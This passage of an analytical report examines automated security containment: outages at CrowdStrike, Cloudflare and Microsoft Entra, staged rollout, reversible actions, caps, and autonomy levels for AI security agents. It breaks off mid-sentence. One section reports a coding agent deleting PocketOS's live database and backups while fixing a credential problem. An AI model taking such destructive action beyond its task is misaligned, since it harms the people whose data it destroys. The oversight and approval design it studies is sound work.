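In live systems, fast security actions have crashed millions of computers, taken websites offline and locked employees out of their accounts. As far as the companies' own reports show, the mistakes in the three cases below came from people and ordinary software, not AI models.

### A detection rule that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's customers run a program called a sensor on their machines, which looks for attacks and can block them. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updates the sensor. One is to release a new version, which CrowdStrike puts through automated and manual tests, then releases to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers can also stay one or two versions behind.

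CrowdStrike used a faster process to release new detection rules, so that its sensors could keep up with attackers. A program called the Content Validator checked each rule, and the company then released the rule without a staged rollout. CrowdStrike stresses that these rules are settings rather than code, which probably explains the lighter testing. But code in the sensor has to read the rules, and part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the machine.

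The error dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike released a sensor that could monitor how Windows programs pass messages to one another. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), rules for this monitoring could specify 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare them with. The test rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the tests did not reveal the missing value. Four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April also caused no problems.

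On 19 July, a new rule checked the 21st field for a specific value. The validator passed the rule because it was also written to expect 21 values from the sensor. The list was shorter than that, so sensors tried to read past its end, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike sent the rule out at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then the rule had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing it protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but a machine that kept crashing at startup might never download the correction. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of Windows sensors were back online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, ten days after the crash. These percentages include sensors that never crashed, so the affected machines recovered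 more slowly than the figures suggest.

The rule gathered information on possible new attack techniques "as part of regular operations", and CrowdStrike doesn't mention any attack that the rule had to stop that morning. The company had built a fast route for emergencies but also used it for routine work such as this rule.

Testing the rule on a few real sensors would have revealed the problem, probably within minutes. The crash happened the next time Windows notified the sensor of a message between programs, and Windows programs exchange such messages constantly. A person who only read the rule might well have approved it, because it was valid under the definition the validator used.

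CrowdStrike now tests every new rule more thoroughly and releases it in stages, first to a small group of machines and then to larger and larger groups. It waits after each stage to see how the machines behave, but doesn't say for how long. It also lets customers choose when and where to install new rules. On the day of the crash, its engineers wrote a check that detects the original mismatch by counting the values a sensor supplies.

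### A firewall change that took websites offline

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks, had good reason to hurry in December 2025. It was responding to a newly published flaw in React Server Components, software that many developers use to build websites. The flaw let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and TechInformed reports that the React team rated its severity 10.0, the top of the usual scale.

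According to Cloudflare's (2025) post-mortem of its 5 December outage, the company's firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection. Engineers were gradually rolling out a one-megabyte limit to protect more customers when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they switched it off using a system that sends new settings to every server within seconds.

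On servers running an older version of Cloudflare's software, switching off the tool triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Many websites then returned error pages.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Engineers send out the new setting |
| 08:48 | The setting reaches the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts go off |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

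The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Engineers had deployed the urgent change slowly, then used a faster method for a change that could have waited. They followed a written procedure that had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on this kind of rule before.

As at CrowdStrike, the missing check was a trial on a few machines. The alerts took three minutes when the whole network had the new setting. They might have taken a little longer in a trial, but the problem would have been easy to see because every request to an affected website failed, apart from some test pages.

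Most of the outage passed after the alerts and before engineers started reversing the change, which took one minute. Software that automatically reversed the latest change whenever errors jumped might have ended the outage in about five minutes. Speed would have helped here only in undoing the change.

Cloudflare already knew about the risk. On 18 November, another change meant to address a security problem had spread across its whole network and caused a longer outage. The company promised to stop single updates from doing this but hadn't finished the work by December. It then announced a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which put the work ahead of everything else (Cloudflare, 2025).

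Under the post-mortem's remedies, settings get the same gradual rollout, health checks and quick reversal as new software. If a settings file is corrupt, servers will return to a version that worked or let traffic through without scoring it for signs of an attack. Letting traffic through keeps websites online but may admit an attack the firewall would have stopped. Cloudflare therefore expects to let customers of some services choose whether a failure lets traffic through or blocks it.

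### False warnings that locked accounts

The third case most closely resembles a SOC's response to a stolen password. Many organisations manage employee logins with Microsoft's Entra ID, which can warn that someone's credentials have leaked and block the account. In April 2025, it sent such warnings about accounts that had not been compromised.

*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) quotes Microsoft support's explanation to customers. On 18 April, Microsoft discovered that its logs contained some users' refresh tokens, which let people stay logged in without re-entering their password. It corrected the logging and cancelled the tokens in case someone had obtained them. The cancellation accidentally set off warnings that the users' credentials might have leaked.

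A public post-mortem from Microsoft is hard to find, so parts of the case remain uncertain. A spokesperson confirmed to TechRadar that the company had "inadvertently generated security alerts" (*A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*). According to the support notice, the alerts went out over five hours on 20 April, but the writer at Office 365 for IT Pros found that his own account had lost access on 19 April. Many administrators blamed a new Microsoft program that detects leaked credentials, which had appeared in their systems just beforehand. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* also blames that program, although the support notice doesn't mention it.

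The only figures on scale come from anonymous Reddit posts, which Wancore repeats. One administrator wrote that about a third of their company's accounts were locked. A firm that monitors other companies' security said it had received more than 20,000 notifications overnight.

Microsoft had reason to cancel the tokens quickly because a thief might have used them, although it had no sign that anyone had. The lockouts added no further protection, because the cancelled tokens no longer worked.

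Comparing the warnings with other evidence could have shown that they were doubtful. Administrators found no suspicious logins on the accounts, and Petri notes that the warnings reported leaked passwords even for people who log in without one. Checking 300 locked accounts at five minutes each would take an analyst 25 hours, but she could have checked a handful, noticed the same contradiction in all of them, and paused the rest in well under an hour.

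Undoing a lockout took little work. The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros reset his own password, and administrators could mark other users as safe. But the lockouts happened on a holiday weekend, so some people may have waited much longer for an administrator. Nobody has published how long it took to restore all the accounts.

### Rushed repairs in November 2026

A run of outages in November 2026 may be another example. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a newspaper report that bank executives and the US National Security Agency (NSA) told Congress the outages happened because organisations rushed to repair flaws found by AI models, and the repairs overwhelmed their systems. The report relied on three unnamed people, and Stanciuc's outlet hadn't verified it.

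Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, reviewed nine of the outages and found only one, at the NSA, where reporting explicitly mentioned repairing security flaws. Others had different explanations. The software company Workday, for example, told customers that its backup site had unexpectedly written to live databases. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes data science professor Vasant Dhar as saying that "no one has fully explained anything".

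The NSA disruption affected an internal network for classified messages. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and several other sources traced it to repairs of PHP, a common programming language. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days and quotes Clayton as saying some systems had not come back up as expected. Without a post-mortem, we cannot tell whether the agency skipped a test or ran one that missed the problem.

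Even if the NSA's outage was the only one caused by haste, the pressure to hurry is growing. Stanciuc cites press figures that Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. A team with the same testing capacity would have about an eighth of the time to test each fix. AI can therefore lead people to skip checks even when it makes none of the decisions.

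### Why confirmed failures of AI responders are hard to find

There seems to be no confirmed public case from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI security agent wrongly contained live systems. The closest cases involve AI agents doing other work.

In 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* gives the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to fix this by deleting some storage, which turned out to hold the live database and its backups.

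PocketOS rented the storage from Railway, which later recovered the data. Railway already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but not one made by a program. It has since given programs the same 48 hours. The safeguard doesn't slow an agent down, because the agent can keep working while the data remains recoverable.

At Meta, an employee acted on wrong advice from an AI agent, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they didn't have permission to view. A spokesperson quoted in Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* stressed that the agent itself had changed nothing and said further checks by the engineer would have prevented the incident. Requiring a person to carry out the advice didn't prevent the harm, because that person didn't catch the mistake.

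The lack of confirmed cases among security agents doesn't show that they rarely make such mistakes. An employee who loses access complains to the help desk rather than the press. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had to explain their outages because they were public, but a company that wrongly isolates one of its own servers for an hour can deal with it privately. Neither the company nor the agent's supplier has much reason to publicise the mistake. Even the Entra lockouts, which affected many organisations, didn't appear on the page where Microsoft reports problems with its services, according to Office 365 for IT Pros.

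There may also be few failures to report because few organisations let AI agents contain important systems without approval. Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how many actions the agents took, and companies rarely publish that either.

The three main outages show how much damage one mistake can do when a system applies it everywhere, whether a person or a model made it. They don't show how often a model would contain the wrong machine, which only experiments have measured so far.

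An AI agent that handles one alert at a time would usually make its mistakes one at a time, but many organisations may use the same model with the same instructions. If they all receive the same false warning, as Entra's customers did, their agents may all lock the flagged accounts. The supplier might also change the model or its instructions for every customer at once, much as CrowdStrike did with its rules.

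### What staged release saves and how long it takes

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both sent a faulty change to everyone before seeing how it affected a few machines. Staged release is meant to prevent this. The operator sends the change to a small group, waits, and continues only if nothing has gone wrong.

Suppose an operator has 8 million machines. It sends a new rule to 1% of them, to a further 9% after ten minutes, and to the rest after another ten. It stops as soon as the first machines crash, but can't save machines that already have the rule. (The group sizes and times are invented.)

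| Time from installing the rule to the crash | Machines that crash if all get the rule at once | Machines that crash with staged release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8 million | 80,000 |
| 15 minutes | 8 million | 800,000 |
| 30 minutes | 8 million | 8 million |

The last group gets the rule 20 minutes late, and the average delay across all machines is about 19 minutes. If the CrowdStrike rule crashed machines within ten minutes, this schedule would have spared about 99% of them. A fault that takes half an hour to appear would still reach every machine, so the operator has to choose waits based on how long it expects faults to take to appear.

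Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the change is to be faulty and how badly the machines need it. Let *d* be the chance that a change is faulty, *q* the chance that a trial reveals the fault, *L* the loss on each machine that gets a faulty change, and *h* the average harm to each machine from going without the change during the trial. For the machines outside the trial, waiting is cheaper when

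*dqL* > *h*.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one change in 1,000 is faulty, a trial reveals nine faults in ten, each crash costs $500, and a successful attack costs $50,000. The trial then saves an average of $0.45 per machine. It is worthwhile unless, while it lasts, attackers break into more than about nine in every million machines that the change would have protected, or 72 in 8 million. Attackers might break into that many during a mass attack on a new flaw, but are unlikely to while the operator is gathering information on possible new techniques.

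Cloudflare rolled out its main change gradually even while responding to the React flaw, and an operator that accepts some delay for an urgent change has little reason to rush a minor one.

The trial group also has to include the machines that would fail. Cloudflare's new setting caused no errors on servers with the newer software, so a trial on those alone would have found nothing. A random sample of traffic would have made the fault obvious, because if 28% of requests fail, the chance that 20 random requests all succeed is about 0.1%. Rare faults are much harder to find: if a rule crashes only one machine in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 machines will miss it about 90% of the time.

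A few minutes may be enough to notice a crash, but not a wrongful lockout. A rule that locks the wrong accounts looks much the same on the security operations center's screens as one that locks the right accounts, so analysts may not notice the mistake until the owners complain. That could take hours if the lockout happens at five on a Saturday morning.

A SOC can stage the release of changes that affect many people, such as a new playbook that locks any account after a login from a new country. The team could first apply the playbook to one department and wait at least a full working day, because an employee locked out while asleep in her hotel won't report it until she tries to log in the next morning. Isolating one machine to stop one intruder is a single action and can't be staged.

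## Acting first and checking afterwards

A team can't isolate a single machine in stages, but it can often undo the isolation. The argument's third premise, that a human check is worth having only before the action, doesn't account for this. If software locks the employee's account at 22:00 and an analyst unlocks it at 22:20, the check still spares her a night without access, even though it came after the action.

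### How the procedure works

In the stolen-password case, acting first and checking afterwards might go like this:

1. The software applies a narrow containment at once. It ends the suspicious session and blocks the account, but leaves the file server running for everyone else.
2. It records every setting it changed and saves evidence that might vanish, such as the list of open connections. If the containment would destroy some of that evidence, the software saves it first.
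3. It pages the analyst on call and texts the employee a number to ring.
4. A deadline starts, say 30 minutes.
5. The analyst confirms the containment, changes it or undoes it.

Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's widely used security product Defender, does much of this. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which an employee opened a malicious file. Two detectors raised alerts at 09:23:20. The software took 102 seconds to combine the alerts and decide to isolate the machine, 14 more to start isolating it, and another 12 to cut it off. It also set a timer to release the machine automatically.

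A response that takes 128 seconds in total is too slow to stop the 27-second breakout but fast enough to stop the data theft that began at four minutes. Microsoft suggests that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal passwords. But if an analyst had already been at her screen and had judged the case in about a minute, as the analysts in the phishing trial did, the machine would still have been isolated in just over three minutes. Microsoft doesn't say when QNET's analyst looked at the case or released the machine, so the example is better evidence for fast action than for the later check.

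The notification has to make clear that software took the action. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a malicious website. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines. The analysts didn't realise Defender had done this, so they thought the attack was spreading and called in the company's security leaders. In the Microsoft forum post *AIR (Automated Investigation and Response) disables user in Active Directory*, redherring (2025) described similar surprise at a lockout that turned out to be correct.

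Acting first and checking afterwards doesn't help with wrongly dismissed alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review. Even if an analyst does reopen it, the attacker has already had more time to act.

### What a late check costs

The cost of wrongful containment is roughly

wrongful actions × hours until reversal × cost per hour.

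Suppose 2 of the software's 16 daily actions wrongly isolate a machine, as in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. If each isolation costs $200 an hour (an invented figure) and an analyst reverses it after 30 minutes, the mistakes cost $200 a day. If she takes eight hours, they cost $3,200. With that eight-hour delay, software that made a quarter as many mistakes would still lose $800 a day, four times as much as the original software with the 30-minute check.

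Microsoft says it keeps Defender's confidence for containment at 99% or higher. It defines confidence as precision, the share of detections that are correct, and measures it on its own customers' data. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* notes that Microsoft hasn't published an overall false-positive rate, and that the rate at each company depends on what its staff normally do. A company whose engineers' work often resembles an attack could see many more false positives than the average customer.

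Even a 1% error rate can be costly when a system disables many accounts. Microsoft announced that Defender had disabled nearly half a million accounts "in recent months". If 1% of those were disabled by mistake, about 5,000 people wrongly lost access. At $200 per person per hour, that would cost $500,000 if each lockout lasted half an hour and $8 million if each lasted eight hours.

A later check also changes the act-or-check rule, which assumed that nobody would review a containment once the software had made it. Let *a* be the harm a real attack does per hour, *c* the hourly cost of containing a legitimate machine, and *t* the hours until the analyst finishes her check. As before, *p* is the chance that the attack is real. Checking first loses *pat* on average, and acting first loses (1 − *p*)*ct*. The analyst's own mistakes cost about the same in both cases, so they drop out. Acting first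 is cheaper when

*pa* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

The length of the check doesn't affect whether acting first or checking first is better, as long as the harm builds up steadily, because a slower check makes both options worse in the same proportion. If an attack does $1,000 of harm a minute and an isolated laptop costs $200 an hour, acting first is cheaper whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 0.3%.

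But this assumes that releasing the machine ends the loss. Suppose a wrongful containment also destroys something worth *K* that nobody can restore. Acting first is then cheaper when

*pat* > (1 − *p*)(*ct* + *K*).

If the check takes half an hour and the software's action causes a permanent loss of $20,000, acting first is worthwhile only when the chance of a real attack is above 40%. A team deciding where software may act first therefore needs to know which losses would be permanent, because they may matter far more than the hourly cost.

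### How far a team can undo each action

| Action | How to undo it | What doesn't come back | Act before the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a domain | Remove the block | Orders or messages missed meanwhile | Usually |
| End a session | The user logs in again | Unsaved work | Usually |
| Isolate a laptop | Release it | Missed calls and deadlines | Usually |
| Lock an administrator | Another administrator unlocks the account | Time lost on urgent repairs, including repairs to stop the attack | Only if someone else can unlock it |
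| Stop a production database | Restart it and check the data | Sales and other transactions during the stoppage | Rarely |
| Wipe a machine | Restore a backup | Evidence, and files newer than the backup | No |

The grades assume an ordinary office. In a hospital, an automatic action may disconnect a tablet that is showing a surgeon the patient's scans. Even if an analyst releases the tablet after ten minutes, the surgeon has spent ten minutes of the operation without the scans. trackr.live lists tablets in surgical suites among the devices to exclude from automatic actions, and recommends that business managers help draw up the list. Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken the protection. An attacker who reached an excluded tablet could keep using it while staff worked out what to do, so the hospital would need someone who could respond quickly to an alert about it.

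Badlani and Bansal make the same point about cancelled credentials. A company that issues new credentials automatically can easily reverse a mistake, but elsewhere the employee may have to file a support ticket and wait two business days. At $200 an hour, those 16 working hours without access would cost $3,200 per mistake.

Isolation can also be hard to undo for technical reasons. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, machines that reach the internet through a web proxy may not recover from full isolation. Machines that send all their traffic through a virtual private network lose contact with Defender's cloud service once isolated, so a command to release them may not arrive. Isolating a server that hosts virtual machines with Microsoft's Hyper-V cuts off all of them. Microsoft's script for forcing a release works only on recent versions of Windows. A team should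 therefore test the release on its own machines before it lets software isolate them.

Some containment also destroys work. When Defender contains a user, it closes that person's remote desktop sessions and stops the programs running in them. An analyst can restore access in a minute, but a calculation that had been running overnight would have to start again.

Acting first can also destroy evidence. Robert Enderle, an IT consultant quoted by CSO Online, says that security staff used to pull the power plug on an infected machine, which erased its memory. Isolating the machine leaves it running. Defender can also save a package with the machine's running processes, network connections and security log, although Microsoft warns that collection may fail when the battery is low. In an interview with PCQuest, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos recommends storing logs where nobody can alter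 them.

### When nobody answers

At the deadline, the software has to release the account or keep it locked. If it releases the account, an intruder can carry on, and one who knows the time limit only has to wait. If it keeps the account locked, the employee in her hotel stays locked out until someone finds the case.

These products generally lift containment automatically. Defender releases a contained user within five days and also ends device isolation after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. The automation described in Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* isolates a machine for one day by default and can open a ticket so that someone follows up. Check Point recommends leaving the option to require prior approval switched off. Even with automatic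 release, a wrongful containment can be expensive, costing $8,000 if it lasts five eight-hour working days at $200 an hour.

A single default can't suit every machine. Suppose an alert has a 90% chance of being a real attack, releasing the isolated machine would let a real attack do another $50,000 of harm, and nobody can review the case for eight hours. Releasing the machine costs $45,000 on average. If it is a laptop whose downtime costs $200 an hour, the 10% chance of a false alarm makes the average cost of keeping it isolated $160, so the software should keep it isolated. If it is a payment server that earns $100,000 an hour, that average rises to $80,000, and releasing it is cheaper.

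The software can also do something between the two. It might page a second person, then let the employee back into her email once she enters a code from her phone, while still blocking her access to the contracts and customer records. A thief with only her password couldn't enter the code.

Undoing a containment also takes permission. Releasing a contained user in Defender requires the Global Administrator role, which Microsoft advises customers to reserve for emergencies. A night-shift analyst might recognize a mistaken containment within minutes and then wait hours for someone who can reverse it.

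Containment can also end by accident. Some companies run programs that regularly check that every active employee has a working account, and Microsoft warns that such a program could unlock an account in the middle of an attack. Defender now has a status column that shows whether each containment is still in force, because the ordinary log records only that the software took the action. Microsoft also tells analysts to finish investigating before they release anything, since the attacker might resume.

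### Partial measures that buy time

A partial measure hinders the attacker without shutting the user out. It leaves more time to respond, sometimes enough for a person to approve the stronger action before the software takes it. For example, requiring a fresh login with a phone code takes the employee a minute. Blocking deletion protects files and backups while everyone keeps working, though it doesn't prevent theft.

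Slowing file transfers does help against theft. Suppose a login from a new country triggers an alert just as the attacker starts copying files, which will take 12 minutes. The SOC where software gathers the evidence but no analyst is on call needs 28 minutes to respond, by which time the attacker has everything. If software cuts the account to a tenth of its normal speed after one minute, the remaining 11 minutes of copying take 110, and the attacker has only about 31% of the files when the SOC responds. An analyst still examines the case before anyone locks the account, and if the login came from an employee on a business trip, the employee has only had about half an hour of slow downloads.

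Microsoft (2026) describes a partial measure used during an attack on an educational institution with more than 2,000 devices. The attacker had taken over administrator accounts and could use group policies, the settings that administrators send to many Windows machines at once. He first created a policy that switched off Defender's protections. Defender responded by temporarily blocking new policies, eventually on 700 machines. About ten minutes after the first policy, the attacker created another to distribute ransomware, but no machine was encrypted through that policy.

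Microsoft estimates that the measure protected about 85% of devices from the first policy, which implies that the rest weren't protected in time. The attacker also sent ransomware to machines directly and encrypted a few that way, although by Microsoft's own figures about 97% of the devices he tried to encrypt escaped. The pause in policies was useful in the last ten minutes, but Defender had raised alerts on the first day, four days before the ransomware came, and a thorough human investigation could have started then. This weakens Microsoft's claim that the case proves people can't keep pace with such attacks.

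Defender can also take partial measures when it finds signs of password theft on a machine. According to Microsoft, it can restrict the accounts whose passwords were probably exposed before anyone misuses them. It blocks new sessions but leaves existing ones open, so nobody loses work in progress. Acting this early means restricting some accounts that no attacker would have used. Bugal also describes blocking a user's new sessions during an investigation, and accepts that this may interrupt legitimate work.

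A delay helps only if someone uses the extra time. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, sends suspicious transfers to a queue of analysts and counts an alert as expired if its window passes before anyone resolves it. It assumes that a review typically takes six minutes and that analysts refuse 85% of fraudulent transfers from stolen accounts, but only 55% when a swindler has talked the owner into paying. Nobody has measured those rates. If they are about right, holding a transfer for an hour would work much better against a thief than against a swindler, because the analyst sees the real customer asking to pay the swindler.

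### Caps on automatic actions

Software that takes hundreds of reversible actions at once can still do serious damage, as the Entra lockouts showed. An hourly cap on its actions, like staged release, limits how far a mistake spreads before anyone notices. Once the software reaches the cap, a person must approve any further actions.

Suppose faulty evidence makes the software isolate 300 laptops at once, and the team notices after two hours. If each isolated laptop costs $200 an hour, the mistake costs $120,000. If the software could isolate only five laptops an hour, at even intervals, it would isolate ten before the team noticed. Those ten would be isolated for about an hour each on average, and the mistake would cost about $2,000.

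The only easily found independent test of Defender shows why a cap matters. CSO Online reports that Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, built a network with 18 users and simulated an attacker using several of their accounts. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator account, which manages the others. A cap of three an hour would have let most users keep working, and a rule against disabling the last administrator account would have left someone able to restore the others.

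The test shows that this can happen, but not how often, because it used only one small laboratory network. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but told CSO Online that customers should keep the feature on and exclude particular users or machines where necessary. Microsoft's manual recommends containing no more than 100 devices at a time, but only because larger numbers may slow other machines down.

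A cap can also protect an attacker. In the attack on the educational institution, Defender contained more than a dozen accounts and machines in the final stage, and a cap of five an hour would have delayed most of those actions. An attacker might also deliberately trigger false alarms to use up the cap. Whoever approves the permitted actions could set a separate cap for each, with a high limit for requiring users to log in again and a very low one for locking administrator accounts.

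### Whether the later check happens

In a busy SOC, analysts may never do the checks they postpone. Microsoft reports that 42% of alerts go uninvestigated because teams lack the capacity, and Badlani and Bansal cite a survey by the security company Vectra AI that puts the share of unaddressed alerts at 63%. Acting first may make this worse. An analyst has a strong reason to look at a request for prior approval, because the attack continues while she delays. Once the software has isolated the machine, she can reasonably turn to something that seems more urgent. QNET's parent company praises Defender because its staff can start work "knowing the situation is already under control".

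Those surveys count alerts, though, and containments are much rarer. Checking the simulated company's 16 daily containments at five minutes each would take 80 minutes, compared with more than six hours for all 76 alerts. Most teams could probably find 80 minutes if containments had their own queue and analysts took them first.

Locked-out employees will also press the team to act, but their complaints are a poor substitute for a check. An intruder can call the help desk too, and nobody calls about a correctly isolated machine that is due for automatic release with the attacker's program still on it.

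Bugal considers reviews of automated decisions especially important in the first 90 to 180 days. That is a sensible time to review most closely, but a team that stopped afterwards might not notice if its supplier changed the model or a new backup program began to set off false alarms. If Slankamenac is right that perhaps 1–2% of actions will need reversing by hand, software that takes 16 actions a day would make a mistake only once every three to six days, and analysts who find so few mistakes may start to skim their reviews.

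A team could make the software's permission to act depend on the checks. For example, once checks on five containments are overdue, the software would need approval to isolate anything else. Managers would then notice neglected checks because the response would slow down. But a SOC that is unstaffed overnight could reach that limit when nobody is there to give approval, and an attacker may be counting on that. To avoid leaving the network open until morning, the team could let the software keep using partial measures, such as requiring fresh logins and slowing transfers, after it loses permission to isolate machines.

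## Rules approved in advance and checks made by software

People could decide in advance which actions software may take, on which systems and on what evidence, or a program could test each proposed action before it runs. Either would be an alternative to having a person check each case, which the argument's fourth premise requires. Neither takes a person's time during an attack, so a team could use both even when it has only seconds to respond.

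### Deciding before the attack

Slankamenac objects to investigations that run automatically and then wait for one person to approve the response. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act if limits are built in* (2026), he proposes that people set the policy and approve only decisions with serious consequences. Company leaders would specify which processes nobody may interrupt, and security specialists would turn their answers into settings. Some actions would always be forbidden to the AI agent.

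Deciding on rules in advance can include people who are unlikely to be available during an attack. The analyst on duty at 22:00 may be good at recognising a stolen password but not know that the file server also prepares the next morning's payroll. The finance director knows this, but nobody is likely to reach her within four minutes.

In August 2026, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser published the Security Autonomy Matrix, a table for recording such decisions. His summary for SANS sorts an agent's actions into five kinds (reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting) and gives each kind its own level of autonomy.

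| Level | What the AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | All the work |
| Advisory | Recommends an action | Carries it out |
| Supervised | Acts after approval | Approves each action |
| Conditional | Acts within set limits | Handles the exceptions |
| Independent | Acts alone | Audits the actions afterwards |

Zeltser calls the step from Supervised to Conditional the biggest jump in authority, because the AI can then act without anyone approving each action.

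A team fills in one row for each kind of work in which the AI's mistakes could be harmful or hard to reverse. Here is an example row for stolen passwords, with invented entries listed vertically. "Write" covers changes the AI can undo itself, such as locking an account.

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Read | Independent: the agent searches login records, file logs and travel bookings |
| Write | Conditional: after a login from a new country and the opening of more than 100 files, it may lock the account, up to three an hour and never an administrator's |
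| Send | Conditional: it may text the employee a number to ring, in fixed wording |
| Delete | Supervised: an analyst approves the wiping of any machine |
| Who answers for it | The head of the SOC |
| Harm that remains | A travelling employee may lose access until an analyst responds |
| When to reconsider | After two wrongful lockouts in a quarter, or a change of model |
| Expiry | After six months |

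When the attacker opens the 101st file, the agent locks the account and texts the employee without waiting for anyone. If the account belongs to an administrator, or the agent has already locked three accounts that hour, the case goes to an analyst. If the attacker has also infected a laptop, the agent can propose wiping it, but an analyst has to agree.

*Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a one-page guide to the same method, recommends that an expired permission fall back to Supervised until the accountable person renews it. The agent would then stop locking accounts by itself, which gives the head of the SOC a reason to review its record promptly. The guide also recommends requiring approval or setting tighter limits for actions that could do significant harm when the AI reads text from outsiders. The cap of three lockouts an hour is one such limit.

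Zeltser would let an agent start at Supervised and move up once its record supports the change. But a short record is weak evidence. An agent that proposes 30 lockouts in a quarter and is wrong one time in 20 on average would still have a perfect record for the quarter about 21% of the time.

A fixed number of mistakes is also a poor test for when to withdraw an agent's permission. Zeltser gives the example of an email agent that loses permission after removing two legitimate messages in a quarter. An agent with a 1% error rate would make at least two mistakes in about 4% of quarters if it took 30 actions per quarter, but in about 80% if it took 300. A limit on the share of wrong actions would be fairer because it accounts for how many actions the agent takes.

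The record also depends on whether the approvers notice mistakes. *Tips for Leaders* warns that they will trust the AI's proposals too readily, and recommends that someone recheck a sample of what they approve. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts accepted 54% of the false "malicious" verdicts. If approvers accepted mistaken lockouts at the same rate, the agent's record would show fewer than half of its mistakes, and the team might promote it on that basis.

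### How products set the limits

According to the *Security Operations Glossary* of D3 Security, which sells response software, customers choose one of four modes for each class of alert: Deterministic, AI-Assisted, AI-Led or Autonomous. The mode determines whether and how the software carries out a response. Each command also has a tag that sets its approval requirement. A customer could therefore let the software handle stolen passwords in Autonomous mode and still have to approve a destructive command.

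D3 Security argues that built-in tags are more reliable than a thousand settings maintained by hand. The tags do make it less likely that one careless setting removes an approval. But a tag that depends only on the command is the same for isolating a receptionist's laptop as for isolating a payment server. To distinguish the two, the software also needs a list of important machines, and someone has to keep that list up to date.

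Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* describes another product in which teams decide where the AI acts alone and where it waits for approval. SentinelOne says its AI carries out more than 8,500 critical investigations a day. The announcement is little evidence of how well approval in advance works, because it counts investigations rather than containments and gives no example of a limit that a customer has chosen.

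### Whether approving a rule verifies its cases

People can check a rule with fixed conditions against many cases at once. Before the head of the SOC approves the lockout rule, she can run it on last year's logs. Suppose it would have locked 40 accounts, 36 belonging to employees on business trips and four to employees whose passwords a thief was using. She would then know that nine out of ten of those lockouts would have been mistakes.

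She could still sensibly approve it. With the costs from the earlier laptop example, acting first is cheaper whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 0.3%, and here it is 10%. But she has checked only the policy, including its mistakes, and not the verdict on any future employee, so someone still needs to look at the case of the employee in the hotel afterwards.

Testing the rule on old logs is less informative if one of its conditions is a model's estimate, such as that someone has probably stolen the password. The measured error rate would hold only for that version of the model and for similar attacks.

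Fixed conditions can also fail in cases their authors didn't foresee. Suppose the company holds its annual meeting in Lisbon, and on the first morning 300 employees each log in from Portugal and download a folder of 120 documents. All of them meet the conditions, and only the cap of three an hour prevents a mass lockout. The conditions would also miss an attacker who copies 90 large files.

The outcome for the attacker with 90 files depends on what the software does when no rule applies. If it may take only the actions a rule permits, a person has to check his case, which is slow. If it may take any action no rule forbids, the response is fast but unverified. D3 Security has its software send an investigation to a person when it can't get the evidence it needs. That would catch a missing log, but not the mistake in Lisbon, where every log is present and the conditions are wrong for the day.

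Approving rules in advance therefore works for fast, familiar attacks. If an attack is fast and new, there may be no suitable rule, and an analyst may still respond too late.

### Checking a plan against the rules

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models follow rules for incident response. It used 200 closed incidents from the SOC of an unnamed financial organisation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote two response plans per incident, one with the rules in the prompt and one without, for a total of 800 plans. The models could propose, but not carry out, five actions: collecting evidence, isolating a machine, resetting administrator passwords, blocking an outside address and restoring a machine.

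An ordinary program then checked each plan and repaired it. It applied three types of rule:

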